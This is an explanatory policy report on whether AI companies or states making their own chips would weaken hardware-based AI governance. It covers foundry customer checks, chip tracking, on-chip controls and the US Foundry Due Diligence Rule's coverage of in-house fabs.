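# Would vertically integrated chip production weaken hardware-based AI governance?

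## How AI chips are made and where governance takes hold

Hardware-based AI governance means using computer chips to control who can build powerful AI systems, at what scale and on what conditions. Governments already do this. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China. Researchers have proposed other methods, including registers that record where every advanced chip goes and circuits that stop a chip from working for an unlicensed user.

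*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases the case for hardware-based governance on four properties of hardware. Large AI projects need data centres that are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, inspectors can count chips and measure their performance, and very few companies make the best ones. The last property reflects how the industry currently divides its work. Most AI chips come from companies that design them and pay a contract manufacturer to make them. Under vertical integration, one owner carries out successive stages of production, which for chips include at least design and manufacture. If AI companies or states integrated production in this way, some of the points where governments can now intervene might move or disappear.

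### From design to data centre

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a convenient example. Newer products have long overtaken it, but its construction is well documented and its successors are made in the same stages.

Nvidia's engineers turn performance targets into an abstract model of the circuit's logic. They then convert that model into a physical layout using specialised software from suppliers such as Cadence and Synopsys. They design some circuit blocks themselves and license others. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the design time for a cutting-edge AI chip at a year or longer. Throughout, the designers work from a process design kit, the factory's technical data on what its production process can make. The design is therefore specific to one manufacturer's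 process from early on, and the two companies are in contact long before production starts.

The finished design files go to a fabrication plant, or fab. The fab or a specialist mask shop uses them to make photomasks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip and work roughly like stencils.

The next stage is wafer fabrication, which TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, does for the H100. A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a mask, wash away part of the coating and etch the material underneath. Other machines implant substances that change how parts of the silicon conduct electricity, or polish the surface flat. The cycle repeats over hundreds of steps, first forming the transistors (80 billion in an H100) and then the metal wiring that connects them. The finest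 patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Dust or a slight misalignment can ruin a chip, so manufacturers track their yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

The processor needs memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips with electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* names SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. These companies make memory in a different kind of fab from TSMC's. An OECD study of the world's wafer capacity found that a small number of highly specialised fabs dominate both advanced logic (processors) and commodity memory, and that fabs can seldom substitute for one another. A company that wanted to make everything inside an H100 would probably need two kinds of fab and a packaging plant.

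During packaging, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into separate pieces, called dies, tests them, and mounts each good processor die beside its memory on a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. The H100 has room for six memory stacks, though most versions ship with five switched on. The package then goes through final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages. Outside packaging and testing companies, or OSATs, such as ASE and Amkor, usually do this work for ordinary chips, but the big chip manufacturers increasingly do it themselves for AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that processor dies are in fabrication about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and in packaging about 8 weeks before.

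Contract manufacturers handle the final assembly. Nvidia uses Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, among others. They mount the packaged chips on circuit boards, install the boards in servers and put the servers in racks. The racks go into data centres, some owned by large cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) and others by specialists such as CoreWeave. AI developers who own no data centre rent time on these servers.

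### Three things that "making its own chips" can mean

*Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, sorts the companies in this chain by business model. A fabless designer, such as Nvidia, designs and sells chips but owns no fab. A foundry, such as TSMC, makes chips to other companies' designs. An integrated manufacturer, such as Intel or any of the three memory suppliers, designs, makes and sells its own chips.

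An in-house fab makes chips mainly for the company or group that owns it. The categories overlap, as at Samsung, which makes its own chips and also takes outside orders. It therefore acts as a foundry for some wafers and as an integrated manufacturer for others. For governance, who ordered a wafer often matters more than what kind of company owns the fab.

News reports about a company "making its own chips" can refer to different changes. Usually, the company designs a chip and a foundry makes it. Google has done this for years with its Tensor Processing Units, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have followed. Jackson and Hogg use the term "systems companies" for firms that design chips for their own products and services and outsource the manufacturing. This arrangement is now common and gives foundries more designers to work with, but the same few fabs still make the wafers.

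*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the engineering behind governance proposals, reports that as of 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel had fabs that could make the most advanced processors. TSMC makes chips for customers. Intel also designs AI processors, but has won only a very small share of that market. An AI company that built its own advanced fab, as the Terafab project in Texas proposes, would be doing something new.

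The remaining possibility is that a state builds a supply chain that other governments cannot interrupt, as China is trying to do. This doesn't require any company to integrate vertically. Huawei can design an AI chip and SMIC, a Chinese foundry, can make it, just as TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, except that Huawei and SMIC both answer to Beijing. An American company with its own fab in Texas, by contrast, would be vertically integrated but still subject to American law and dependent on ASML's machines. Much of the confusion about vertical integration comes from treating a change of owner as a change of jurisdiction.

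### Where the governance tools act

Foundry know-your-customer (KYC) rules act when a designer places an order, before any wafer enters production, and again at packaging. They are meant to stop a buyer who may not legally have advanced AI chips from getting a foundry to make them under a false description or through a front company. The difficulty is that a foundry may not be able to tell what the finished product will do. A customer might order a die with slightly too few transistors to arouse suspicion, then have a different company package it into a product that exceeds the legal limit. That example comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The Bureau (BIS) is the US agency that runs export controls. It placed the reporting duty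 on manufacturers because only a small number can make such chips, while the designers and packagers they work with are far more numerous. The rule's term for these manufacturers is "front-end fabricators", which it explains as makers of chips designed by another party. So the scheme assumes two companies, one that wants chips and one that checks, and with an in-house fab both roles fall to the same owner. (Some proposals put a KYC duty on cloud companies that rent out computing power. That is a separate tool and acts much later, at the data centre.)

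Chip tracking follows chips after they leave the fab. A registry would give each advanced chip an identifier at manufacture and record where it goes until it is destroyed. Location verification would check that the chip is at its recorded location. One method is to send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The immediate purpose of tracking is to catch smuggling, but states that had agreed to limit AI development could later use the same records to count one another's chips. Ansari rates registries and software-based location checks as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

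The US Congress is considering including the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would have the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of security mechanism, including on-site audits and location signals from the chip (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives have privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The passage that Rehman quotes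 applies to chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one. On that wording, a chip made and used inside the United States would not be covered, whether it came from a foundry or from the fab of the company using it.

On-chip governance mechanisms are functions in the hardware or firmware that report, prove or limit how or where someone uses the chip. They are meant to extend control past the point of sale. One proposal would have the chip count its operations against an allowance, then slow down or stop when the allowance ran out until a regulator issued a new licence. The designer has to include the circuit in the chip's layout, and the manufacturer has to build it as designed. Any such mechanism also needs a root of trust, the part of the chip that holds its secret keys and checks that its firmware is genuine. Nvidia's H100 already has one, with keys fused into the chip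 during manufacture, but it was built to protect cloud customers' data and does not protect against physical attacks on the processor. The licensing systems have yet to be developed. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take leading chip firms 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the chips in use carried them.

### What would count as weakening

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes three things a government gains from control over chips: visibility (knowledge of who is developing AI and how), allocation (the ability to steer computing power towards some users and away from others), and enforcement of rules. A change in who makes chips weakens a governance tool if the tool then covers fewer chips, provides less reliable information, or becomes harder to enforce.

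Coverage is the simplest of these to measure, if chips are weighted by performance, since a thousand H100s matter more than a thousand older processors. Reliability depends a lot on whether someone with no stake in the answer has checked it. A foundry knows which production process it used for a wafer, whatever the customer claims about the product, and that knowledge is a useful independent check even when the foundry wants to keep the customer. Cost rises with the number of sites and companies that a regulator has to watch. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or better, few enough for an inspectorate to visit them all.

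The effect of vertical integration has to be judged against current governance, which is imperfect. The Bureau of Industry and Security concedes that its controls have not entirely prevented the diversion of advanced chips to China. No regulator uses off-switches or operation counters yet, so they have no track record to compare against. For those, the sensible comparison is between how hard they would be to introduce while foundries make nearly all AI chips and how hard it would be if foundries did not.

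A supply chain can also do well on one of the three measures and poorly on another. If an American AI company moved production from TSMC to an in-house fab in the United States, US law would still cover all its chips, but there would no longer be an outside check on the company's claims about them. A Chinese foundry might vet its customers carefully and keep excellent records, but that wouldn't help a US regulator who had no right to see those records.

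## The theoretical argument that few chipmakers make AI easier to govern

The worry is that in-house fabs would weaken governance by adding chipmakers. To govern AI through computing power, a government has to know who makes the chips and be able to hold those companies to rules, and each extra maker adds cost and another chance of error. In-house fabs would also remove a separate company with its own records, because the buyer and the manufacturer would be the same.

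All of this is plausible, but it leaves out where the fabs are and whom the government is worried about, and both matter a lot.

### How an observation became policy advice

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* treats concentration mainly as a support for the other properties that make chips governable. A government can count or withhold chips more easily if one company fabricates nearly all of them. Entering the industry is also slow and expensive, so the list of companies to watch changes little from year to year. The paper cites American controls on chipmaking equipment as its example of a government already using this concentration. It also briefly acknowledges that these features of the supply chain could change.

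Research on verifying AI treaties makes the same point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that monitoring the supply of AI chips is comparatively easy because their production needs fewer than 20 fabs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider the worst case, in which governments decide to stop all production of new AI chips. They think a halt is technically feasible today because only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers would have to stop, but they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles.

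Ansari is more worried about how long the number of chipmakers will stay small, and calls the concentration of advanced manufacturing a "structural contingency" on which all hardware-level governance depends. The more production spread, the less leverage export controls would have, and the more running a chip registry would be like tracking an ordinary commodity. Several on-chip mechanisms a treaty would need are still years away, so manufacturing could spread before they are ready.

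In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and recommends keeping the supply chain concentrated. The paper lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI development. One is losing the ability to track the production of new chips. Barnett rates this as difficult to reverse, the middle of three grades between reversible (such as tampering with chip monitoring) and almost impossible to reverse (such as continued algorithmic progress). According to Barnett's table of dependencies, this loss can lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model. It also makes other problems worse. For example, untracked chips are a bigger threat if developers have learned to train a model across many small sites or need fewer chips to train it.

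Barnett therefore calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it, chiefly through export controls on manufacturing equipment. Barnett expects that keeping production concentrated and tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding chips that manufacturers have already sold.

In two and a half years, an observation that the industry had few chipmakers had become a recommendation to keep it that way. But these works are mostly about chip production spreading from country to country. Ansari's example is China's investment in its own chip industry, and Barnett wants to keep fabrication from reaching additional countries. An American AI company with a fab in Texas would not spread production to a new country, so it isn't obvious how much of the argument applies.

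### Whether regulators have to watch the makers

A government can also watch the data centres where chips end up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests this may be enough for domestic regulation, which is not very adversarial. It probably isn't enough between rival states, because a state could build secret data centres or divide a training run among several sites. Tracking chips from production onwards is more useful there. So the number of fabs matters less to a government regulating its own companies than to one checking a rival's compliance with a treaty.

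Regulators can also monitor earlier stages of the supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tracking critical manufacturing tools and components, and creating a registry to which chipmakers and fabs would report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Because the makers themselves would report, most of this requirement would work for a fab that has no outside customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would start monitoring at the production of high-bandwidth memory and processor dies and continue through server assembly. It would also monitor key inputs such as EUV machines.

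An AI company with its own fab would still have to buy lithography machines from ASML, and memory from one of three suppliers unless it made its own. From those suppliers' records, a regulator could learn that the fab exists and roughly how much it could produce, but much less about what the finished chips can do, and nothing about where they went. To learn that, the regulator would need access to the fab. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists checks that inspectors could make there, such as whether the fab makes only authorised designs, whether it stays under a production ceiling, or whether new chips contain the required governance mechanisms.

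Governing compute requires someone to observe chip production or use at some point between the lithography machine and the data centre, but it does not necessarily require control over the chipmakers. The chipmakers matter more when the other points are hard to monitor.

Production controls also only cover new chips, whoever owns the fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect dangerous models to need less computing over time. As the amount falls, smaller data centres become a threat, and governments have more trouble finding them. In principle, a secret fab could eventually become feasible too, but it would still be larger and easier to detect than the small data centres that governments would already be failing to find. If that is right, a few extra fabs are unlikely to be the first thing that causes a treaty to fail.

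### Number, size and jurisdiction

Having more chipmakers raises the chance that an inspectorate gets at least one dishonest account of production, but not necessarily the share of chips it should expect to miss. Suppose an inspectorate has a 98% chance of getting an honest account from any one maker, and its failures are unrelated. The chance that every account is honest is about 94% with three makers and about 67% with 20. Yet if each failure hides a maker's whole output, the inspectorate should expect to miss 2% of chips in both cases.

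How much leakage a rule can tolerate depends on its purpose. Export controls meant to keep a rival some distance behind can still work with a 2% leak, but a treaty meant to prevent every dangerous training run might not. Barnett argues that even if governments can track most chips, the remainder may be enough for a large unmonitored run. He estimates that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 processors. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. At that count, 100,000 chips is about 0.5% of the total, so a maker with a very small market share could supply them.

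The assumption that failures are unrelated is also questionable, because fabs in one country answer to the same agency under the same law, and that agency can send the same inspectors to each. Even one new fab in a country that refuses inspectors is a much bigger problem than a new American fab, which gives the US government another site to visit.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, summarises Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's 2019 account of how states turn economic networks into weapons. A state with jurisdiction over a network's central nodes can deny adversaries access (the chokepoint effect) and collect information from whatever passes through (the panopticon effect). Both powers depend on the state's legal reach. On this theory, the United States would keep most of its leverage if ten companies, rather than one, had fabs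 under its jurisdiction. It would lose some leverage if even one advanced fab were beyond its reach, whoever owned it.

Barnett's advice fits this reading fairly well. Barnett prefers a narrow supply chain, partly because it leaves fewer facilities to monitor. But at a minimum, Barnett asks governments to let manufacturing equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime. That condition applies to countries and doesn't limit the number of companies.

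Jurisdiction can change, though. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns specifically about a country joining the agreement, building up an AI chip supply chain and then withdrawing. With working fabs, that country could keep making chips for many years, whereas a stockpile is fixed in size and gradually goes out of date. The risk is the same for a foundry and an in-house fab, and it's a reason to care where fabs are even when every government is cooperating.

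### What the outside company contributes

In-house production increases the number of chipmakers only if the company builds a new fab. Buying an existing plant would leave the number of sites unchanged. The loss of an outside manufacturer is harder to avoid, because an in-house fab by definition belongs to the company that uses its chips.

In *On Labs and Fabs*, a working paper that maps the relationships among 25 companies in the AI supply chain, Aguirre (2024) argues that vertical integration tends to make a company's operations less transparent. Aguirre gives the example of Google, whose Tensor Processing Units are harder to get information about than Nvidia's processors. Nvidia's customers know how many chips they bought, and some disclose the number publicly, whereas Google mostly puts its chips in its own data centres.

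Google's chips are a slightly awkward example for the case against in-house fabs, because a foundry makes them. Google designs the chips and uses them itself, which is enough to remove most of the public record of them. The foundry still has production records, which a regulator with the right powers could request. If Google also made the wafers, those foundry records would not exist.

The best evidence that this matters comes from taxation. When one company sells to another, both keep a record of the sale, so an inspector who distrusts the seller can ask the buyer. Inside an integrated company, the same transfer leaves only internal records, which one management controls. According to Aguirre, economists have fairly well established that vertically integrated firms can dodge taxes more easily. There is much less research on disclosure rules, which chip governance would need. The tax comparison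 probably overstates the problem with in-house fabs, because chip inspectors can check more than paperwork. Advanced fabs are enormous, and their electricity use alone indicates whether they are running.

A company that keeps all the chips it makes gives smugglers fewer opportunities. Chips are usually diverted through resale, and each sale adds another party who might divert them. Chips that stay with their maker also have a known owner from the start, which is not true of all existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that, of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million more are attributed to China, and the remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

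Barnett recommends using government policy to reach a similar outcome. Governments would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer them towards renting computing power remotely, which keeps the hardware in a few large data centres. A company that makes chips only for its own data centres does this without being required to. The protection is incomplete, because the company could still rent computing power to the wrong customer or sell its old chips when it replaces them.

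A chip owner that keeps every chip it makes is helpful if the rules are meant to keep chips from a foreign military or a smuggler. This protection is worth less if the rules are meant to limit what AI developers may train, because the owner is then the regulated party and already has the chips. The government would then worry less about diversion than about the company understating how many chips it made, which an in-house fab makes easier.

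### Binding one company or several

Integration could also make some rules quicker to carry out. Aguirre suggests that companies in control of several stages could align their technology and set standards more easily, and might quickly adopt measures such as monitors and shutdown mechanisms built into AI chips. In a chain of contractors, the designer has to add the circuit, the foundry has to build it correctly, and somebody has to install and manage the secret keys. Any of them can object to the cost or wait for the others. The management of an integrated company can order all of these steps itself.

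This is a reasonable guess, but there is no evidence for it yet. Aguirre raises it in a discussion of open research questions and gives no example of an integrated chipmaker that adopted such a mechanism faster than its competitors. A chipmaker that could act quickly also might not want to.

An integrated AI company would have strong reasons to resist limits on AI. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political and economic power and use it to oppose restraints, much as they already lobby against regulation. TSMC has no AI model of its own, so it might lose some orders if training runs were limited, whereas the same limit would restrict the main business of an AI company with a fab. The government would have fewer companies to instruct, but the most important one would have more reason to resist and would hold all the evidence.

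One possible remedy is unbundling, which Aguirre borrows from electricity and railways, where regulators have made companies separate the network from the services that run on it. An AI company might similarly have to keep its fab in a separate business, with its own books and a duty to report what it supplied. That would restore some of the paper trail without closing the fab. It might also eliminate the savings that made integration attractive, and Aguirre describes unbundling's effects on consumers in other industries as mixed.

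### The case against concentration

One objection to preserving concentration, even if it helps governments, is that it helps some at the expense of others. Ansari notes that remote shutdown and location locks would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over critical infrastructure, and expects chip-importing countries to resist. Countries with little computing power of their own would have few ways to influence the rules. One proposed answer is to require approval from all or most of a group of governments before certain actions, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

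Resistance to the rules could also destroy the concentration of chipmaking they depend on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that cutting a country off from chips gives it more reason to build a separate supply chain. A government that restricts chips too freely may therefore weaken its own leverage.

Having few chipmakers also risks regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to steer the regulator. When a few firms supply something everyone needs, officials depend on them for information and cooperation. Akimitsu describes a loop, drawn from the economist Luigi Zingales, in which a company uses its market power to gain political power, which it then uses to protect its market. Having few suppliers would help an industry agree on a safety standard, but it can also help them fix prices, as it did in the memory industry. Memory makers including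 Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty to fixing prices between 1998 and 2002, and the criminal fines came to more than $730 million. Both companies are now among the three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory.

The most practical objection is that a concentrated supply chain can fail all at once. If governments can halt the world's supply of AI chips by closing a handful of plants, an earthquake or a blockade might halt it too. Akimitsu argues that a higher price for a scarce input barely changes the cost of the final product, because the input is such a small part of that cost. The greater danger is losing the input altogether. Studies of natural disasters support this, finding that damage to a supplier hurts its customers most when they cannot easily replace what it made. Security is a similar problem. Ansari points out that a hostile state could insert a backdoor at a foundry and have it copied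 into an entire production run.

For reasons like these, Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* gives roughly the opposite advice to Barnett's. Its suggestions for diversifying the supply chain include subsidies for chip plants. The two positions are partly compatible, because new fabs in countries that accept the same rules would reduce the danger of a single failure while keeping production subject to those rules. That would meet Barnett's minimum condition, though not the larger aim of keeping the number of facilities small.

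### Ownership and jurisdiction together

The table below compares the two kinds of change. A fab is inside the regime if the governments that set the rules can make its owner follow them and can check compliance.

When a company inside the regime moves production from a foundry to its own fab, the government loses the separate records the foundry kept. It can partly replace these with inspections and reporting duties, and having fewer sales to track helps somewhat. Outside the regime, the government has no right to demand records from anyone, so it matters much less whether one company holds them or two. The theory therefore predicts a larger loss when a fab is outside the regime than when its owner uses the chips itself.

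| | Inside the regime | Outside the regime |
|---|---|---|
| **Foundry** | Strongest position. The government can bind the maker and compare its records with the customer's. The main weakness is diversion after sale. | Weak position. Two companies hold records, but the government cannot demand them. It has to rely on equipment controls and intelligence. |
| **In-house fab** | The law still applies, and fewer chips change hands. The government loses the outside check and needs inspectors to replace it, above all if the owner is the developer it wants to restrain. | Weakest position, but only slightly worse than a foundry outside the regime. There is no second company whose records or staff might reveal what the fab makes. |

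## What foundry customer checks require and whether they reach an in-house fab

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made processor dies that ended up in Huawei's Ascend AI chips, even though Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered the dies, presented them as its own product, and then diverted them to Huawei. Nobody outside the scheme seems to have noticed until October 2024, when TechInsights researchers identified TSMC's work inside two Ascend models, the 910B and 910C. A foundry like TSMC ought to be the easiest kind of chipmaker to police, because it is within reach of American law and keeps its own record of every order.

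A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), signed by its chairman, John Moolenaar, puts the number of dies in the millions and the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million. Both figures are outside estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the findings of an investigation. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, and sixteen months later Moolenaar still described the penalty as potential. The sum is plausible because the legal maximum is twice the value of the transactions, which would be about $1 billion if the wafers were worth $500 million. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, paid that maximum, about $252 million, when it settled a separate case in February 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

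Very few companies could have filled Sophgo's order, and the one that did was probably the most closely watched chipmaker in the world. Having so few manufacturers did not by itself stop the diversion, but it made the response simpler because BIS, the US export-control agency, could write a new rule for a handful of companies.

The old checks depended too much on what customers told the foundry. From October 2023, foundries had to treat a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which the warning sign did not cover, could also exceed the legal performance limit. Some contracts also barred foundries from examining a customer's design files. Even with the files, an engineer can struggle to tell how fast the finished product will be.

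### What the rule requires

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which foundries have had to follow since 31 January 2025, reverses the starting assumption. A foundry or packager that wants to export a logic chip must presume that it is a controlled AI processor for data centres if it is made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with transistors that are not flat. BIS chose this test because a foundry can apply it without asking the customer.

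The legal definition of a controlled chip uses a score called total processing performance, which is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip is controlled if it scores 4,800 or more, which takes 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. A chip that scores at least 1,600 is also controlled if its score divided by its die area in square millimetres is 5.92 or more. A chip that scores exactly 1,600 meets that second condition if its die is about 270 square millimetres or smaller.

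The foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- A designer whom the government trusts provides a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip is below these limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (a group that includes China), and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on a government-approved list does the packaging and confirms the same thing.

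For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres has an estimated 20 billion, which is under the limit, but two of these dies in one package would have 40 billion. The rule therefore relies on whoever assembles the final package. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, which is far over the limit.

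A chip that fails all three tests is not banned, but the foundry must follow the same licensing rules as it would for an acknowledged AI chip. Those rules include an exception that lets AI chips from trusted designers move between companies outside the embargoed countries for development, production or storage. Without this exception, each batch of Nvidia dies sent to a foreign packager might need its own licence.

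### Which designers the government trusts

Approved designers are one of two kinds of trusted designer that BIS recognises. The first list of them had 33 names, including Nvidia, Intel, Tesla, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but not SpaceX, xAI or OpenAI. A company that wants to join must describe its ownership and the advanced chips it plans to work on, keep records, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A committee of several agencies then reviews the company's compliance history and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country cannot join.

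Authorized designers have not gone through this vetting. To qualify, they must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of a set of countries that mostly cooperate with US export controls, have no parent in Macau or an embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry must complete a know-your-customer form of 21 yes-or-no questions. Some are basic, such as whether the customer lacks a website. Others ask whether its senior engineers also work for a blacklisted company, whether it is ordering more chips than a business of its size should need, or whether it is paying too much. Before going ahead, the foundry must investigate any "yes" it cannot explain.

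Every quarter, the foundry sends these forms to BIS with the name of each product and the quantity sold. BIS's export regulations (2025) require these reports for sales to authorized designers but not approved ones, though BIS can ask for more if it becomes worried about a particular company. So the foundry sends no quarterly report under this rule on the chips it makes for Nvidia, Alphabet or Tesla. That makes sense because the rule is meant to expose front companies, and these companies are already well known. If an approved designer moved production to its own fab, the government would therefore not lose a regular foundry report on that designer.

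Authorized status was due to become temporary on 13 April 2026. A designer would then have had to apply for approval, and would have kept that status for only 180 days after applying. Days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at BIS, told S&P Global (2026) that the extension preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries. Others took it as a sign that the agency had fallen behind.

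### Whether the rule still has force

For much of 2025 and 2026, it was unclear whether a foundry that ignored the rule would face any consequences. The presumption determines how a chip is classified, but a separate rule must require a licence for chips in that class. The worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published one day before the foundry rule. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

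In a letter dated 17 July (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had accidentally removed the licence requirement that made the foundry rule work. A foundry could presume that a die was an AI chip, find that no enforced rule required a licence for the customer's country, and ship it. Warren thought this brought back the conditions that had let Huawei get its dies.

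Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, took a less alarming view of the law, advising clients in mid-2026 that the foundry rule remained in effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded in May that the press release announcing non-enforcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, told clients in its summary of that decision that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. But a foundry had little reason to worry about a requirement that the agency had publicly promised not to enforce.

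Moolenaar wrote to BIS on 6 August 2026 asking it to settle the matter. As far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule, but he worried that they might stop or later use the ambiguity as a defence. He suggested that BIS either publish guidance, or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide licence requirement for exports by foundries and packagers.

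BIS had already confirmed on 31 May that exporters need a licence to supply AI chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). This requirement covers customers whose Chinese parent is known but is less effective against customers that hide it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified in July that supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would break the rules. According to Warren, he did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement, which would apply even when the foundry did not know its customer was a front.

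BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and amends the foundry presumption. BIS is unlikely to have amended a presumption it thought had lapsed, so the amendment is the nearest thing to a public answer on whether the presumption was still in effect. BIS may not have made the decision alone, though, because its announcement (BIS 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new rule.

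The amendment makes the presumption harder to overcome for some designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). In the Korean trade press, 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported that the United States had sharply reduced the fast track through approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through paper companies in third countries. The article added that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies could suffer.

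The November rule may still leave a gap. It replaces the worldwide licence requirement with requirements for particular countries, adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those already covered. BIS's summary does not mention the separate worldwide requirement for foundries that Moolenaar proposed. If the rule has no such requirement, a Chinese front company could set up in an unlisted country. The foundry would have to presume that the company's dies were AI chips, but would not need a licence unless it discovered who was behind the order.

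### Whether an in-house fab counts as a "front-end fabricator"

The rule imposes duties on packagers and front-end fabricators. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes a front-end fabricator as a company that makes chips designed by another party. By that description, a company that makes only its own designs would not be a front-end fabricator.

The definition that BIS added to the regulations is different because it does not mention another party. It describes a business that "provides front-end fabrication services to produce an integrated circuit", by forming circuits on a wafer with processes such as photolithography and etching. One could argue that a company doesn't provide a service to itself. But in the same list, BIS defined packagers as companies that offer "third-party" services, and it left "third-party" out of the definition of a fabricator. A lawyer could reasonably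 say that the omission was deliberate.

The definition in the regulations seems slightly more likely to include an in-house fab than to exclude it. The definition carries more legal weight than an explanation in the introduction, and that explanation comes in a passage about an earlier rule. BIS could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the definition.

Intel is a partial precedent. BIS put it on both the approved-designer and approved-packager lists, so the agency plainly had integrated manufacturers in mind when it wrote the rule. But Intel's inclusion on these lists does not establish whether every duty of a fabricator applies when Intel makes its own chips.

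Even if the definition covers in-house fabs, the checks would lose most of their value there. When the designer owns the fab, the datasheet that overcomes the presumption is the company's statement about its own chip. If the company also does the packaging, it counts the transistors itself. It would fill out the know-your-customer form about itself and have no sale to put in a quarterly report. BIS wrote that relying on the customer's word was not enough, except where the government had vetted the company or another safeguard applied. For an approved company with a fab, almost the only remaining safeguards would be that vetting and the threat of an on-site review.

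Whether the rule covers an in-house fab may also depend on corporate structure. If one company in a group owns the fab and another designs the chips, the fab is more clearly providing a service to another party. An AI company that put its fab in a subsidiary could therefore fall under the rule while a competitor that ran an identical fab as an internal division might not, a difference unrelated to the risk of diversion.

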